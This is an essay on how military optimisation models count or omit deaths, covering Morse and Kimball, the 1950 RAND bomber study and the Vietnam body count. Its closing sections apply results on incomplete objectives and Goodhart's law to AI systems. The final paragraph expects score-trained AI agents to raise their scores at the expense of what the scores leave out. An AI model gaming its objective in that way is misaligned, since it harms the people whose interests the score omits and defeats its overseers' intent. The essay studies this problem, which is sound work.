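# Human life and moral costs in military optimisation models

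## How an optimisation model turns a decision into a calculation

A military optimisation model describes a choice in numbers so that a calculation can find the best option by one stated measure. The choice may be which bombers to buy, how many merchant ships to sail together, or which targets to strike first. Armed forces took up this approach in earnest during the Second World War, when Britain and the United States attached civilian scientists to their commands. Many of these choices affect who is likely to die, whether aircrew, sailors or people living near a target. The calculation includes only what someone has entered as a number, so whoever builds the model decides how to treat those deaths, even if only by leaving them out.

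### The parts of a model

Morse and Kimball belonged to the US Navy's wartime research group, and their textbook *Methods of Operations Research* (1951) draws largely on the group's work. One of its examples is simple enough to show every part of an optimisation model. The problem is to decide how many bombs a patrol plane should carry when it hunts enemy vessels at sea. The plane can lift enough fuel for six hours of flight, but each bomb weighs as much as an hour's fuel, so a plane with two bombs can fly for four hours and a plane with five bombs for only one. The crew drops one bomb on each vessel it sights.

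The number of bombs is the decision variable, the quantity that the planner can set. The objective function is the single quantity that a model maximises or minimises, here the average number of vessels bombed per flight. A constraint is a condition that every option must meet. In this case, the number of bombs plus the hours of flight cannot exceed six. The optimum is the option that does best on the objective function while meeting every constraint.

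Suppose that crews sight one vessel an hour on average. Morse and Kimball's formula, which allows for chance variation in sightings between flights, then gives about 1.9 vessels bombed per flight with two bombs, 2.3 with three and 1.9 with four. Three bombs is the optimum, because a crew with fewer too often sights a vessel after running out, and a plane with more has to turn for home too early. The common-sense rule of matching bombs to expected sightings also gives three, since a plane that carries three bombs flies for three hours and can expect three sightings. But the rule fails when vessels are scarce. At 0.3 sightings an hour, it suggests carrying one bomb, while the formula favours two, because the extra vessels bombed on occasional lucky flights more than make up for the hour of flying lost by carrying the second bomb.

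Larger models have more of the same parts. Manne (1956), in *Costs and benefits in mathematical programming*, applied linear programming to the monthly plans of the US Military Air Transport Service. Linear programming is used for problems in which costs and results rise in proportion to the quantities chosen, and it can handle far more variables than a planner can by hand. It replaced trial and error, and Manne aimed to adapt the plans faster when the task changed and to get more work out of the same resources.

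A great many military problems fit one general form. Let x stand for all the decision variables together: so many aircraft of this type, so many of that. Let cost(x) be what the plan costs and effect(x) what it achieves, and let E be the least effect that the commander will accept. The problem is then:

minimise cost(x) subject to effect(x) ≥ E

The problem is to find the cheapest plan that achieves at least E. It can also be reversed, to find the plan with the largest effect within a fixed budget.

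### Three fleets

An example with invented figures will serve from here on. An air force must destroy 100 targets, and three fleets can each do it.

| Fleet | Aircraft | Cost | Crew deaths | Targets destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cheap propeller aircraft | $400m | 1,000 | 100 |
| B | Jets | $600m | 100 | 100 |
| C | Jets with escape capsules | $900m | 40 | 100 |

The air force can also mix the fleets, and the targets destroyed, dollars spent and crew lost scale with the share of each fleet used. Half of fleet A and half of fleet B together destroy 100 targets, cost $500m and lose 550 crew. This example takes the figures in the table as given, but in a real study each would be an estimate. The estimate of deaths might be the least certain, since it depends on how well the enemy shoots.

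Write a, b and c for the share of each fleet that the air force buys. None of the three can be less than zero. In millions of dollars, the problem in its general form is:

minimise 400a + 600b + 900c subject to 100a + 100b + 100c ≥ 100

So far, the problem does not include the column of crew deaths. The number of deaths for any mix is deaths(x) = 1,000a + 100b + 40c, and the modeller has four options for handling this expression.

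- Leave the deaths out. The problem stays as it is written above.
- Cap them. The modeller adds a second constraint, deaths(x) ≤ D, where D is the largest number of deaths that the air force will accept. The solution then also yields a shadow price, which is how much the best attainable cost improves when the air force loosens the cap by one death.
- Report them as a second objective. The modeller works out cost and deaths separately and shows the commander the efficient frontier, the mixes that cannot be improved on one count without getting worse on the other.
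- Price them. The modeller picks a sum of money v for each death and minimises cost(x) + v × deaths(x).

The same table can lead to different purchases depending on which of these four the modeller adopts and on the value of D or v. All four also depend on the assumption that the rest of the model measures the right thing, and that "targets destroyed" is the air force's real aim. Wartime experience gave good reason to doubt assumptions of that sort.

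### Guns that seldom hit anything

Early in the war, air attacks seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The obvious remedy was to equip the ships with anti-aircraft guns and crews to fire them, and this was done on some ships. But the guns were expensive and were also needed elsewhere. The navy could spare little training for the gunners, and a single gun had little chance of shooting down an attacker. Morse and Kimball report that the argument over whether to continue had lasted nearly a year when analysts examined the records of ships with and without guns.

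The analysts first found that gunners had shot down the attacking plane in only about 4 per cent of attacks, which seemed to be decisive evidence against the guns. They then realised that they had been counting the wrong thing, because the guns were on merchant ships to protect the ships. They had used aircraft shot down as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what is really wanted. It was a bad proxy because a pilot under fire may survive but bomb less accurately.

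So they compared ships that had fired on their attackers with ships that had not. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic*, an essay on a naval history website, reports that firing cut the chance of being sunk in level bombing attacks from 25 per cent to 10 per cent, with similar figures for dive-bombing. That is a factor of two and a half, and Morse and Kimball calculated that the guns more than paid for themselves if they cut the risk of sinking by more than a factor of two. By this measure the guns look well worth their price, although they look nearly useless by the earlier one.

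The second answer, that the guns were worth their cost, is less secure than Morse and Kimball's remark that the analysis "finally settled the question" suggests. Nobody chose at random which ships would fire. A ship caught by surprise might neither fire nor turn in time, and losses among such ships would make the guns on other ships look more effective than they were. Morse and Kimball themselves warn elsewhere in the book that naive statistics on uncontrolled operations can lead to serious errors, and two and a half is not far enough above two to leave much room for error. These doubts do not weaken the objection to counting aircraft shot down.

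The size of convoys, the groups in which merchant ships crossed the Atlantic under escort, raised the same difficulty. The measure that mattered was the percentage lost of all the ships that crossed, and by that measure large convoys were plainly better. The number of ships sunk per attack did not show this advantage, because German submarines sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one. If an attack sank three ships, for example, a convoy of thirty lost a tenth of its ships and a convoy of sixty lost a twentieth. According to Naval Gazing, large convoys were also only very slightly easier for the enemy to find.

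Morse and Kimball's next case after the guns bears more directly on deaths. The Allies fitted 590 merchant ships with nets, hung out on booms, to stop torpedoes. Analysts who later reviewed the programme estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three to four ships with their cargoes, but that fitting them had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth. They recommended that no more ships be fitted. Morse and Kimball call the review broad in scope and list its contents as money spent against the value of ships saved, time and cargo space lost, and the labour of building and maintaining the nets, but they do not list the sailors. Leaving out the crews did little harm in the case of the guns, because a ship that stays afloat generally keeps its crew alive, so counting ships favoured the same choice as counting men would have. The nets, however, made crews safer while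 costing more than they saved. It is impossible to tell whether including the crews' lives would have reversed the verdict, because the published figures do not cover them.

### From operations research to systems analysis

During the war, this work was called operations research. Morse and Kimball define it as a scientific method of giving executives "a quantitative basis for decisions regarding the operations under their control". According to the Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research*, the US Navy's group began with seven people in May 1942 and had seventy-three by the end of the war, including physicists, biologists, actuaries from the big insurance companies and a champion chess player.

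Morse and Kimball held that the analyst's numbers were a basis for the decision but seldom the whole of it. Politics, morale and tradition could matter a good deal and were "impossible to express in numbers", and the executive was responsible for adding them before deciding. The guns, for example, made merchant crews feel somewhat safer. The analyst could point out such effects but "does not and should not make the decision". Choosing the measure, however, involved both of them. A traffic system could be judged by the accidents it prevents, the traffic it carries, or the ratio of the two. Morse and Kimball say that the executive must help to decide, which is sensible, since the choice depends partly on how much delay a life is worth, and that can't be determined from traffic data.

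After the war the US Air Force turned to RAND, a research organisation in California, for advice on forces that did not exist yet. RAND's method, which became known as systems analysis, compared whole weapon systems by their modelled cost and effect. Kahn and Mann (1957), in the RAND memorandum *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, say that it relates to operations research roughly as strategy does to tactics. In wartime operations research, analysts looked for the best use of known equipment, with a definite objective and an enemy whose weapons and aims were fairly well understood. Systems analysts had to design a force for situations five, ten or even fifteen years off, and also decide under what conditions and for what purpose anyone would use it. Kahn and Mann admit that there was sometimes no definite objective. Almost any honest and technically competent person had been able to produce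 something useful during the war, but they write that such people "often don't do very well" in systems analysis.

One reason must be that mistakes had become harder to catch. The navy tested the advice on convoys by sailing larger ones and counting the losses. Nobody could test a bomber force meant for a war ten years away, so a badly chosen measure might go undetected through the whole study.

RAND's economists used the term "criterion problem" for the difficulty of choosing the measure by which options are ranked. Two analysts can agree on every figure in the table of fleets and still disagree about whether to rank the fleets by cost, by deaths or by some combination. Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division, and his colleague Roland McKean wrote in 1960 that "there is no all-purpose criterion" (quoted in Watts, 2017, *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*).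 They thought the right test depended on the alternatives open to the decision-maker, on what had to be taken as given, and even on what it was feasible to measure. The last condition is worrying where deaths are concerned, since a harm may be left out of the criterion simply because it is hard to measure. James Schlesinger, writing at RAND in 1967, expected some improvement in the measures used for large questions but thought they would always contain a substantial subjective element.

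Watts goes further and argues that the problem has no general solution. He grants that this is a conjecture, which he can support with cases but perhaps never prove, and that he did not pick his cases at random. Even if he is right, some measures are still better than others. The analysts could explain that counting aircraft shot down was a mistake because the count did not track what the guns were for. Apparently, analysts did not usually take such care. The operations analyst Gordon Raisbeck devotes much of *How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis* (1979) to his own blunders. He concludes that he and many others had gone wrong more often by putting too little effort into choosing a measure than by putting in too much.

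Watts recounts that RAND's economists discovered the criterion problem through faults in RAND's own early work, including the large study of strategic bombing that a team under Edwin Paxson finished in 1950.

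## The RAND bomber study of 1950

RAND began the study in 1946 with two aims. The Army's air arm, which became the US Air Force in 1947, wanted advice it could soon use on the bombers it had or was about to receive. Several people at RAND wanted a mathematical science of warfare, an idea they took from Warren Weaver, who had headed a government panel of applied mathematicians during the war. Weaver hoped to measure the "military worth" of any weapon or tactic, by which he meant "the largest excess of return over cost". According to Watts, the interim report of 1946 dealt almost entirely with engineering, such as how a bomber's weight, engines and wings affect one another.

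By mid-1947 RAND had hired Edwin Paxson to lead the central calculations. He had done operations research for the American Eighth Air Force in England during the war. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, adds that he had also worked with the mathematician John von Neumann on a model of a duel between a submarine and a destroyer, with payoffs in tons of shipping saved or lost. Paxson shared Weaver's ambition and set out to put every part of an atomic attack on Soviet industry into equations.

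The study group was already estimating, for dates up to 1955, the chance that each step of a mission would succeed. The base had to be usable, the bomber had to get past the defences, the crew had to find the target, the bomb had to release and go off, and the crew had to aim it well under the stress of combat. In the simplest calculation, the analyst multiplies these chances together. If each of the five steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the mission succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If the true figure for each step is 85 per cent, the mission's success rate falls to 44 per cent, so modest errors in the estimates can produce a large error in the result.

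Each solution turned up further complications, and by 1949 the work had no end in sight. In June of that year the Air Force asked RAND to recommend a diameter for a new atomic bomb. Frank Collbohm, who ran RAND, used this narrow request to press Paxson's team for definite results by the Air Force's deadline of January 1950. Banzhaf says instead that, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the Air Force asked RAND to design an attack. Watts's dates are easier to believe, because a team could hardly have started such a study after August and finished it by the following March.

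### The model and its answer

Paxson cut the problem down to one that a calculation could finish. The team took as given a stock of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that goes into an atomic bomb, and a sum of money to buy, run and maintain a bomber force for four years. It then looked for the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in an initial strike. Let x stand for the numbers and designs of bombs and bombers, B for the money and F for the fissile material. The problem is then:

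maximise damage(x) subject to cost(x) ≤ B and fissile(x) ≤ F

The damage was hard to estimate because it depended on how many bombers would get past the Soviet defences. Paxson's team treated each meeting between a bomber and an interceptor as a two-player game and simulated the manoeuvres in a special research room. Bellman and Blackwell (1949) studied a similar game at RAND in *A Bomber-Fighter Duel*, where a fighter with a single burst of rockets attacks a bomber that fires back intermittently. The fighter pilot must presumably decide when to shoot, since a closer shot is more likely to hit but waiting gives the bomber's gunners more time.

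Paxson and his assistant Edward Quade calculated from their games that an interceptor in a given position relative to a bomber would shoot it down 60 per cent of the time. In the war, interceptors in roughly the same position had succeeded about 2 per cent of the time. Both Watts and Banzhaf take this comparison from Fred Kaplan's history of the nuclear strategists, *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), and Banzhaf calls it an early warning sign that RAND ignored.

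The team used the results of the duels in a much larger calculation. It had well over a hundred equations just for relating an aircraft's shape, size, weight and engines to its performance, and others for logistics, procurement and bases. By the time the team finished, in March 1950, it had compared about 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers.

The team recommended turboprop bombers, whose turbine engines drive propellers, over the jets the Air Force wanted. The turboprops would be cheap, would reach their targets without refuelling, and would perform just well enough to bomb the Soviet Union's key industries once. Banzhaf describes a plan to overwhelm Soviet defences with large numbers of cheap, vulnerable aircraft, many of them decoys carrying no nuclear weapons. Losses would be high, but enough bombs would reach their targets.

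RAND had proposed sending large numbers of crews to their deaths in aircraft that the Air Force's senior officers considered out of date. Many of these officers had been pilots, and Banzhaf writes that they were "apoplectic". General George Kenney of the Air University, the service's centre for officer education, wrote to the chief of staff in June 1950 expressing dismay at the "budget" bombers, and had his staff prepare a detailed critique. But some members of the board that planned the Air Force's research and purchases sympathised with an analysis that took small budgets into account, since President Truman was then holding defence spending down.

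The officers also had reasons to object that were unrelated to the crews. In late 1948 the Air Force had ordered 87 B-47s, its first all-jet bombers, and had settled with Boeing on an all-jet design for the B-52. RAND was telling it to reverse course. The objections that Watts reports from the Air University's critique concern money and the number of strikes. So the officers' anger does not by itself show that RAND reached its answer because it left out the crews.

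### Whether the crews counted

Banzhaf tells the usual story that RAND gave "zero weight to the lives of airplane crews in their objective function" and that this omission led its program to select cheap propeller aircraft. He cites a 1950 memorandum by the RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer and a history of RAND by David Jardini.

But one of Banzhaf's own footnotes lists three alternative versions of the model, which minimised the dollars spent, the tons of aircraft lost or the lives lost for each unit of damage. Watts, citing RAND's own summary of the study, writes that the team ranked bombers by damage for a fixed cost, without regard to losses, by damage per pound of aircraft lost, and by damage per aircrew lost. Maximising damage per crew lost is the same as minimising crews lost per unit of damage, so in both accounts the team ranked the options by the loss of crews at least once.

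The best bomber had a take-off weight of about 107,000 pounds when the team measured damage against money or pounds of aircraft lost, but about 170,000 pounds, nearly 60 per cent more, when it measured damage against crews lost. This was presumably because fewer, larger aircraft could do the same damage with fewer crews at risk. Watts implies that the heavier bomber was also a turboprop. If so, counting crews did not change the choice of a turboprop over a jet.

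Watts gives the unit of loss as "aircrew (airplane)", so a bomber with ten men aboard would count the same as a bomber with three. This is a rough proxy for deaths, and it understates the loss of life on large aircraft if they need large crews.

The claim that crews were given zero weight is therefore true only of the study's main calculation. The team's main objective function left crews out, but a separate version ranked bombers by crews lost. Neither Banzhaf nor Watts describes a version that weighed crews and money together.

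Of the three invented fleets, fleet A destroys the most targets per dollar, and fleet C destroys the most per crew member lost. Many commanders would choose fleet B, because it avoids 900 of fleet A's 1,000 deaths for an extra $200m, but it comes first on neither measure. Similarly, even if turboprops came first on each of RAND's measures, a jet might have come first on a measure that gave some weight to both money and crews.

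### Hirshleifer's diagnosis

Hirshleifer wrote his memorandum soon after the study appeared, and Banzhaf quotes from it at some length. Hirshleifer thought Paxson's team had made two mistakes, both of a kind familiar to economists.

One assumption was that the stock of fissile material was fixed. That is reasonable when planning for a war next month, but a new bomber force takes years to build. In that time a government can pay for more fissile material, so its cost belongs in the budget. Hirshleifer argued that this unnecessary limit, together with a large sum of money, had contributed to the large number of decoys, which served little purpose except to be shot down.

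An example, again with invented figures, shows how this happens. Suppose an air force has material for 100 bombs and money for 500 aircraft, and the defenders can shoot down 300 aircraft but cannot tell which ones carry bombs. If the air force sends only the 100 armed aircraft, the defenders shoot them all down. If it also sends 400 decoys, 200 of the 500 aircraft survive, and on average 40 of the 100 bombs arrive. On these terms the decoys are well worth buying, even though 300 crews are lost.

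With the aircraft held at 500, material for one more bomb adds 0.4 to the number of bombs that arrive. One more decoy adds about 0.12. These are the shadow prices of the two limits, measured in bombs delivered, so material for another bomb is worth more than three decoys. If the air force can also spend its money on bombs, it should buy fewer decoys and arm more of its aircraft, unless the material for a bomb costs that much. Paxson's team could not consider this exchange because it had fixed the amount of fissile material in advance.

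Later events supported Hirshleifer on this point. Watts reports that the American stockpile grew from 170 atomic bombs to 299 during 1950, and to more than 12,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. The team had also assumed that the stockpile would still contain only atomic bombs in 1960, but the United States set off its first thermonuclear device in 1952.

The other mistake was what Hirshleifer called missing prices. A firm can maximise its profit because it sells its products and buys its materials in the same currency. In the bomber study, neither the damage to the enemy nor the crews had a price in dollars. Hirshleifer wrote that the main question was the "cost concept (dollars, crews, or planes) to be used". His list closely matches the three measures in RAND's summary, which suggests that he knew the team had counted crews. On this reading, he was complaining that the team had three measures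 of cost and no rate for converting between them.

He also sketched how to find such a rate. Training a replacement crewman might cost $10,000, yet the Air Force might prefer to lose $15,000 worth of equipment if that would save the man. Planners should then value the man at the most they would give up to save him, "cold-blooded as it may sound". Hirshleifer did not think this removed the difficulty. He wrote that in many respects "lives and dollars are incommensurable, but unfortunately the planners must compare them". Incommensurable goods cannot be measured on a common scale, so he was asking planners for a comparison he thought partly impossible. He and five colleagues returned to the problem in *What Is the Best System?* (1951), and a former Air Force pilot later tried to work out the price from the service's own decisions.

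### Other reasons for cheap aircraft

The limit on fissile material was one of several assumptions that favoured cheap bombers whether or not anyone counted crew losses. Another was the assumption of a single strike. Suppose that a jet costs twice as much as a turboprop, so that the same money buys 200 turboprops or 100 jets, and that bombs are plentiful. The defenders shoot down half of the turboprops on each mission before they can bomb, but only a tenth of the jets. In one strike the turboprops deliver 100 bombs and the jets 90. In a second strike the surviving turboprops deliver 50 more and the surviving jets 81, which brings the totals to 150 for the turboprops and 171 for the jets. The second strike therefore makes the jets the better purchase even if crew losses are given no weight. Over the two strikes, the turboprops lose 150 crews and the jets 19.

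The Air University's staff made much the same objection. They said that RAND had ignored the "salvage" value of bombers that returned and could fly again, and that a more realistic study with several strikes would probably favour the jet. Banzhaf points out that the single-strike assumption also affects how the model values crews. Because the war ends after one mission, a surviving crew has no further use in the model. If there were another mission to fly, even an analyst who cared nothing for the men would want trained crews back.

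RAND also assumed that the bombers would fly only from North America, although the Air Force planned to refuel at America's many bases abroad. This assumption favoured long-range aircraft, and the B-47 had only a medium range. RAND's internal paper *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* suggests that a B-47 carrying a large air-to-surface missile, which shortened its range, might have a combat radius of little more than 1,500 nautical miles. That is less than half the distance from Maine to Moscow. Without bases near the target or fuel on the way, the B-47 was unlikely to do well in the study.

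The modelled duels probably pushed in the same direction, at least for the decoys. In the example above, the defenders shot down 300 aircraft. At the wartime rate, a thirtieth of the modelled one, they would shoot down 10. Then 90 of the 100 bombs would arrive without decoys and 98 with them, so the 400 decoys would get only eight more bombs through. The error's effect on the choice between turboprops and jets is less clear. If jets were as likely as turboprops to meet an interceptor, deadlier interceptors made it wasteful to spend more on each aircraft, but if a jet's speed helped it avoid interceptors, deadlier ones made that speed more valuable.

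The wartime figure came from older aircraft and may have been too low for the 1950s. But the gap is so large that some of the predicted deaths that offended the officers were probably an artefact of the model. The team predicted heavy losses because the interceptors in its model shot very well, and its main calculation attached no cost to them.

Finally, the Air University's staff argued that the case for turboprops depended on comparatively small budgets, and that jets would be more efficient with more money. This is consistent with Hirshleifer's complaint that the budget was large, because he was comparing it with the fissile material, while the staff were comparing it with what the Air Force might one day have. Truman had proposed to limit national defence spending to $14.3 billion for the fiscal year that ended in June 1950. North Korea invaded the South that month, and the Defense Department's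 budget authority rose to more than $47 billion for the next fiscal year and more than $60 billion for the one after.

Paxson's team can't be blamed for failing to foresee the Korean War, but it could have checked how its answer changed at different budgets. If small changes in budget altered the answer, that would have been a reason for caution. Watts thinks the long service of the B-52, which was still flying when he wrote in 2017, goes far to vindicate the officers who rejected the turboprops. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an aircraft can be useful for decades in other roles and still have been the wrong purchase for a single atomic strike on a tight budget.

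The omission of crews' lives therefore explains less of the study's result than the usual account claims. It helps to explain why the team preferred a lighter and cheaper bomber, since the preferred weight rose when the team counted crews. It does not seem to explain the preference for propellers over jets, which the team apparently kept when it counted crews. The Air University's staff expected that preference to disappear under larger budgets or repeated strikes. The comparison is limited because the team apparently counted crews within the same model, which assumed a single strike and distant bases. Separating the causes properly would have required correcting those assumptions and then running the calculation with and without the crews. Neither Banzhaf nor Watts reports that anyone did this.

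### What RAND changed

RAND feared that its first major study might be its last, so it quickly produced a second one under Quade. According to Banzhaf, relying on Jardini, Quade narrowed the question to the choice of bomber, adopted the Air Force's own plan of attack and allowed for more than one strike. These changes addressed some of the officers' practical objections but gave a crewman's life no value of its own, although repeated strikes did give the Air Force a reason to want its crews back.

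RAND continued to model single strikes. In *A sensitivity study of a strategic air attack situation*, Johnson and Thompson (1953) modelled one attack on the Soviet Union, varied the strength of the Soviet defences, and asked how much the best strategy depended on what the attacker knew about them. This was a sensible response to the kind of uncertainty that had been a problem in the duels, since such a study shows a planner whether a wrong guess about the defences would matter.

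RAND also became more modest about what it could put into a model. Edward Barlow was planning a large study of air defence when the criticism arrived. His draft proposal was about 100 pages long, full of mathematics, and made simple assumptions such as a single strike and no submarines. RAND cut it to 16 pages, and Barlow's team later reduced the study's component analyses from 54 to seven. After he finished in 1951, RAND's management decided against further systems analyses of such breadth, and in 1952 it gave up the goal of a mathematical science of warfare. The Air Force took to systems analysis despite the bomber study. It was competing with the Navy for money, and many airmen saw that arguments that looked scientific were useful.

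In 1950 Barlow himself warned that, with this method, factors that analysts could not yet treat quantitatively "tend to be omitted from serious consideration". The warning is sound, but the bomber crews are an awkward example of it, because Paxson's team could count lost crews about as easily as lost aircraft, and did. Lost crews were hard to compare with money, and a planner can leave a loss out of the main calculation for that reason even when he has a good number for it.

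The study gave even less attention to the people in the target cities. The American war plan of January 1949 called for 133 atomic bombs on industrial sites in 70 Soviet cities, and Watts finds it plausible that Paxson's strike was on a similar scale. The study's three measures weighed damage against dollars, pounds of aircraft and aircrews, but not against Soviet civilian lives. Watts faults the study for assuming a single strike and ignoring other ways to use the bombers, such as a limited first attack or an attack on Soviet nuclear forces instead of cities. Difficulty of measurement is unlikely to be the whole reason the study left civilians out, since analysts who could estimate the damage to a factory could have made some estimate of the deaths around it. Former pilots among the study's readers objected on behalf of the crews, but neither Banzhaf nor Watts mentions anyone who did so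 for the civilians.

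## What happens to a cost that the model does not count

RAND's main calculation in the bomber study attached no cost to losing a crew. A cost that a model leaves out tends to rise rather than vary by chance. Armour, escape equipment and long training keep crews alive but cost money, so a planner who looks only for savings will find many in these protections.

When deaths are left out, the model ranks fleet A first among the three invented fleets, at $400m and 1,000 deaths. Suppose that a manufacturer offers a version of fleet A without armour around the cockpit. It destroys the same 100 targets for $398m, but 1,400 crew members die. The model ranks this version first because it is $2m cheaper, so the air force saves $5,000 for each of the 400 extra deaths. That $5,000 per death is an exchange ratio, the amount of one good given up for one unit of another. The model would still rank this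 version first if it saved only one dollar, because deaths do not appear in the objective function.

A longer list of options makes the problem worse. Adding options can never worsen the best result on the counted measure, so analysts have good reason to search widely. Paxson's team compared about 400,000 combinations. But each new option might also save a little money while doing great harm that the model does not count. In the example, adding a fourth fleet to the list is enough to cause 400 more deaths.

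Optimising for what a model counts can also reduce a harm it leaves out. Large convoys saved ships, and so presumably saved sailors, although nobody had included the sailors in the calculation. Whether the omitted harm rises or falls depends on whether reducing it conflicts with the model's objective.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They were writing about AI systems, whose designers give them an objective to maximise, but the mathematics applies to any powerful optimiser with an incomplete objective.

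The model represents the world as a list of L attributes, and a person wants more of each. The person's overall satisfaction, or utility, U rises with every attribute. A resource limit, C ≤ 0, keeps the attributes from all rising together, since C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a machine an objective function that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step until the objective is as high as the limit allows.

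Their first result is that if this process settles, every unnamed attribute ends at its floor. If one of them were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a named attribute. That would increase the objective, so the process would not have reached its highest point. The same reasoning applies to the stripped fleet, where cockpit armour is the unnamed attribute.

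An attribute at its floor may still be tolerable, and the gains elsewhere may be worth it. The second result gives the exact conditions under which the person must end up worse off, by however large an amount one chooses. Roughly, any change to the world, taken far enough, must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and the floor of an unnamed attribute must be low enough. For any level of utility u, these conditions guarantee that one state scores highest on the machine's objective among the possible states worth at least u. From that state, the machine can still lower an unnamed attribute to raise a named one. The new state scores higher, so it must be worth less than u. The machine continues to the highest possible score, so it also ends in a state worth less than u.

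The conditions hold, for example, when each additional unit of resource spent on a good adds less value than the one before. Suppose an air force divides 100 units of resource between striking power p and crew protection q, and the overall value is √p + √q. The objective function includes only striking power.

| Striking power | Crew protection | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
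| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Optimising the incomplete objective helps at first, because the air force began with too little striking power. A commander who checked halfway would find that both the score and the real value had risen, and might conclude that the objective was sound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their example, a system that ranks online posts by two of the four things its designers care about. Overall value rises and then falls, whichever two the objective includes.

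The loss in the table stops at 10.0 because protection cannot go below zero. Deaths have a similar limit, since an air force cannot lose more people than it sends. The first result therefore fits the bomber example better than the second, in which losses can be any size.

The theorem's result depends on its assumptions. If lowering an unnamed attribute frees no resources, the optimiser gains nothing by lowering it. If the overall value were p + q instead of √p + √q, a unit would be worth the same in either place, so moving units from protection to striking power would leave the total at 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the machine must keep every unnamed attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitably built objective is also a gain in overall value. They concede that it is hard to make a machine leave a large and unknown set of things unchanged.

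Another remedy is for a person to keep revising the objective as the world changes. This guarantees some improvement if the objective always includes what the person cares about most at that moment, and if the machine wastes nothing and works slowly enough for the person to react. If the machine might waste something, the safest policy in their model is to switch it off at once.

### How hard the optimiser pushes

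The theorem describes the end point of optimisation, so a planner who stops early may still do well. Several later papers examine when further optimisation starts to make outcomes worse. They often start from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a score as the true goal plus an error. They represent optimisation as keeping only the options that score above a rising threshold. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the true goal keeps rising with the threshold. But in one of their examples, extreme errors are far more common than extreme successes, and large errors tend to go with poor results. The highest scores then come mostly from error, and the true goal falls towards its minimum. *Take Goodhart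 Seriously* (2025) similarly describes further optimisation becoming first useless and then harmful as large errors become more common.

Errors in military models can be very large. In the bomber study, the modelled interceptors were thirty times as deadly as the wartime ones. When a team picks the highest-scoring of 400,000 combinations, it cannot tell from the score alone whether the winner is a good bomber or one that the model overrates.

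Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a bleaker result for very capable AI systems. They argue that giving such a system a fixed objective based only on outcomes tends to end in disaster unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A less capable system with the same objective can still do some good, much as the air force in the table gained at first. Their main proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is rarely true, and they relax this assumption only in a special case. The result also applies less to a bomber study, because the calculation can only select from combinations that analysts enter.

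### Counting part of a cost

A proxy can seem to include a cost while leaving out part of it. Hirshleifer's figure of $10,000 for training a replacement crewman, for example, does not include the loss of the person who died. If the air force adds $10,000 for each death, fleet A comes to $410m, the stripped version to $412m and fleet B to $601m. This rules out the stripped version, but fleet A, with its 1,000 deaths, is still the cheapest.

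Counting a crewman's death only as the cost of replacing him also creates a new way to save money. If the air force halves its spending on training, each crewman costs $5,000 to replace instead of $10,000, but poorly trained crews are more likely to die. If deaths rose from 1,000 to 1,400 as a result, the cost entered in the model would fall from $10m to $7m.

Other proxies reward a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which reaching the goal brings a large reward, followed by a long period with little reward. The objective is correct except that it also gives a twentieth of the large reward for time spent at an intermediate step. The best policy under that objective is to stay at the intermediate step and never reach the goal.

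### The body count in Vietnam

Killing enemy soldiers was at most a step towards what the United States wanted in Vietnam. But a guerrilla war offered few crucial cities to capture, so the military relied heavily on statistics, including the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported. *The War in Numbers* suggests that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary and a former statistical analyst of air operations, may have increased this reliance, but that the military probably would not have behaved very differently without him.

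According to a HistoryNet review, the historian Gregory Daddis argues that the Army tended to measure what was easy to measure, such as bodies, operations and shells fired. Its data showed the United States winning militarily while Hanoi seemed to be winning politically.

Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, later sent 60 questions to 173 generals who had held command in Vietnam, according to War Room, the Army War College's online journal. Nearly two-thirds said that the body count was "often inflated", according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*. One wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their posts. Another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies. These opinions were given after a lost war and do not show how large the inflation was, but the generals had little reason to invent a failing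 of their own army.

In the most serious charge, American advisers alleged in 1969 that a division under General Julian Ewell had driven up its count by killing civilians from helicopters during Operation Speedy Express. Common Dreams' *The Pentagon Book Club* (2010) reports that two Newsweek journalists investigated the operation in 1971, and that one US official estimated that as many as 5,000 noncombatants were killed. If the advisers were right, the measure left out the harm to civilians and even rewarded it, because each civilian death that a unit reported as an enemy death improved its score.

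Historians disagree about how much blame the body count deserves. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that all tools for measuring progress in war have limits that choosing a better measure cannot remove. It rejects the two usual criticisms, that the count was inaccurate and that it was the wrong thing to measure. Some historians think the total may have been about right, since units missed many enemy dead whose bodies they could not reach. But an accurate total would not answer the criticism about incentives, because false reports and missed bodies can both be common and still cancel out.

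The body count gave commanders a reason to behave badly, but some resisted it. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he did not know his division's body count and did not much care, according to another HistoryNet article.

### AI systems and their scores

A bomber model can select the stripped fleet only if someone has included it as an option. But AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, can generate options that their designers never considered. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding high scores, so one would expect some of these systems to raise their scores at the expense of whatever the scores leave out.

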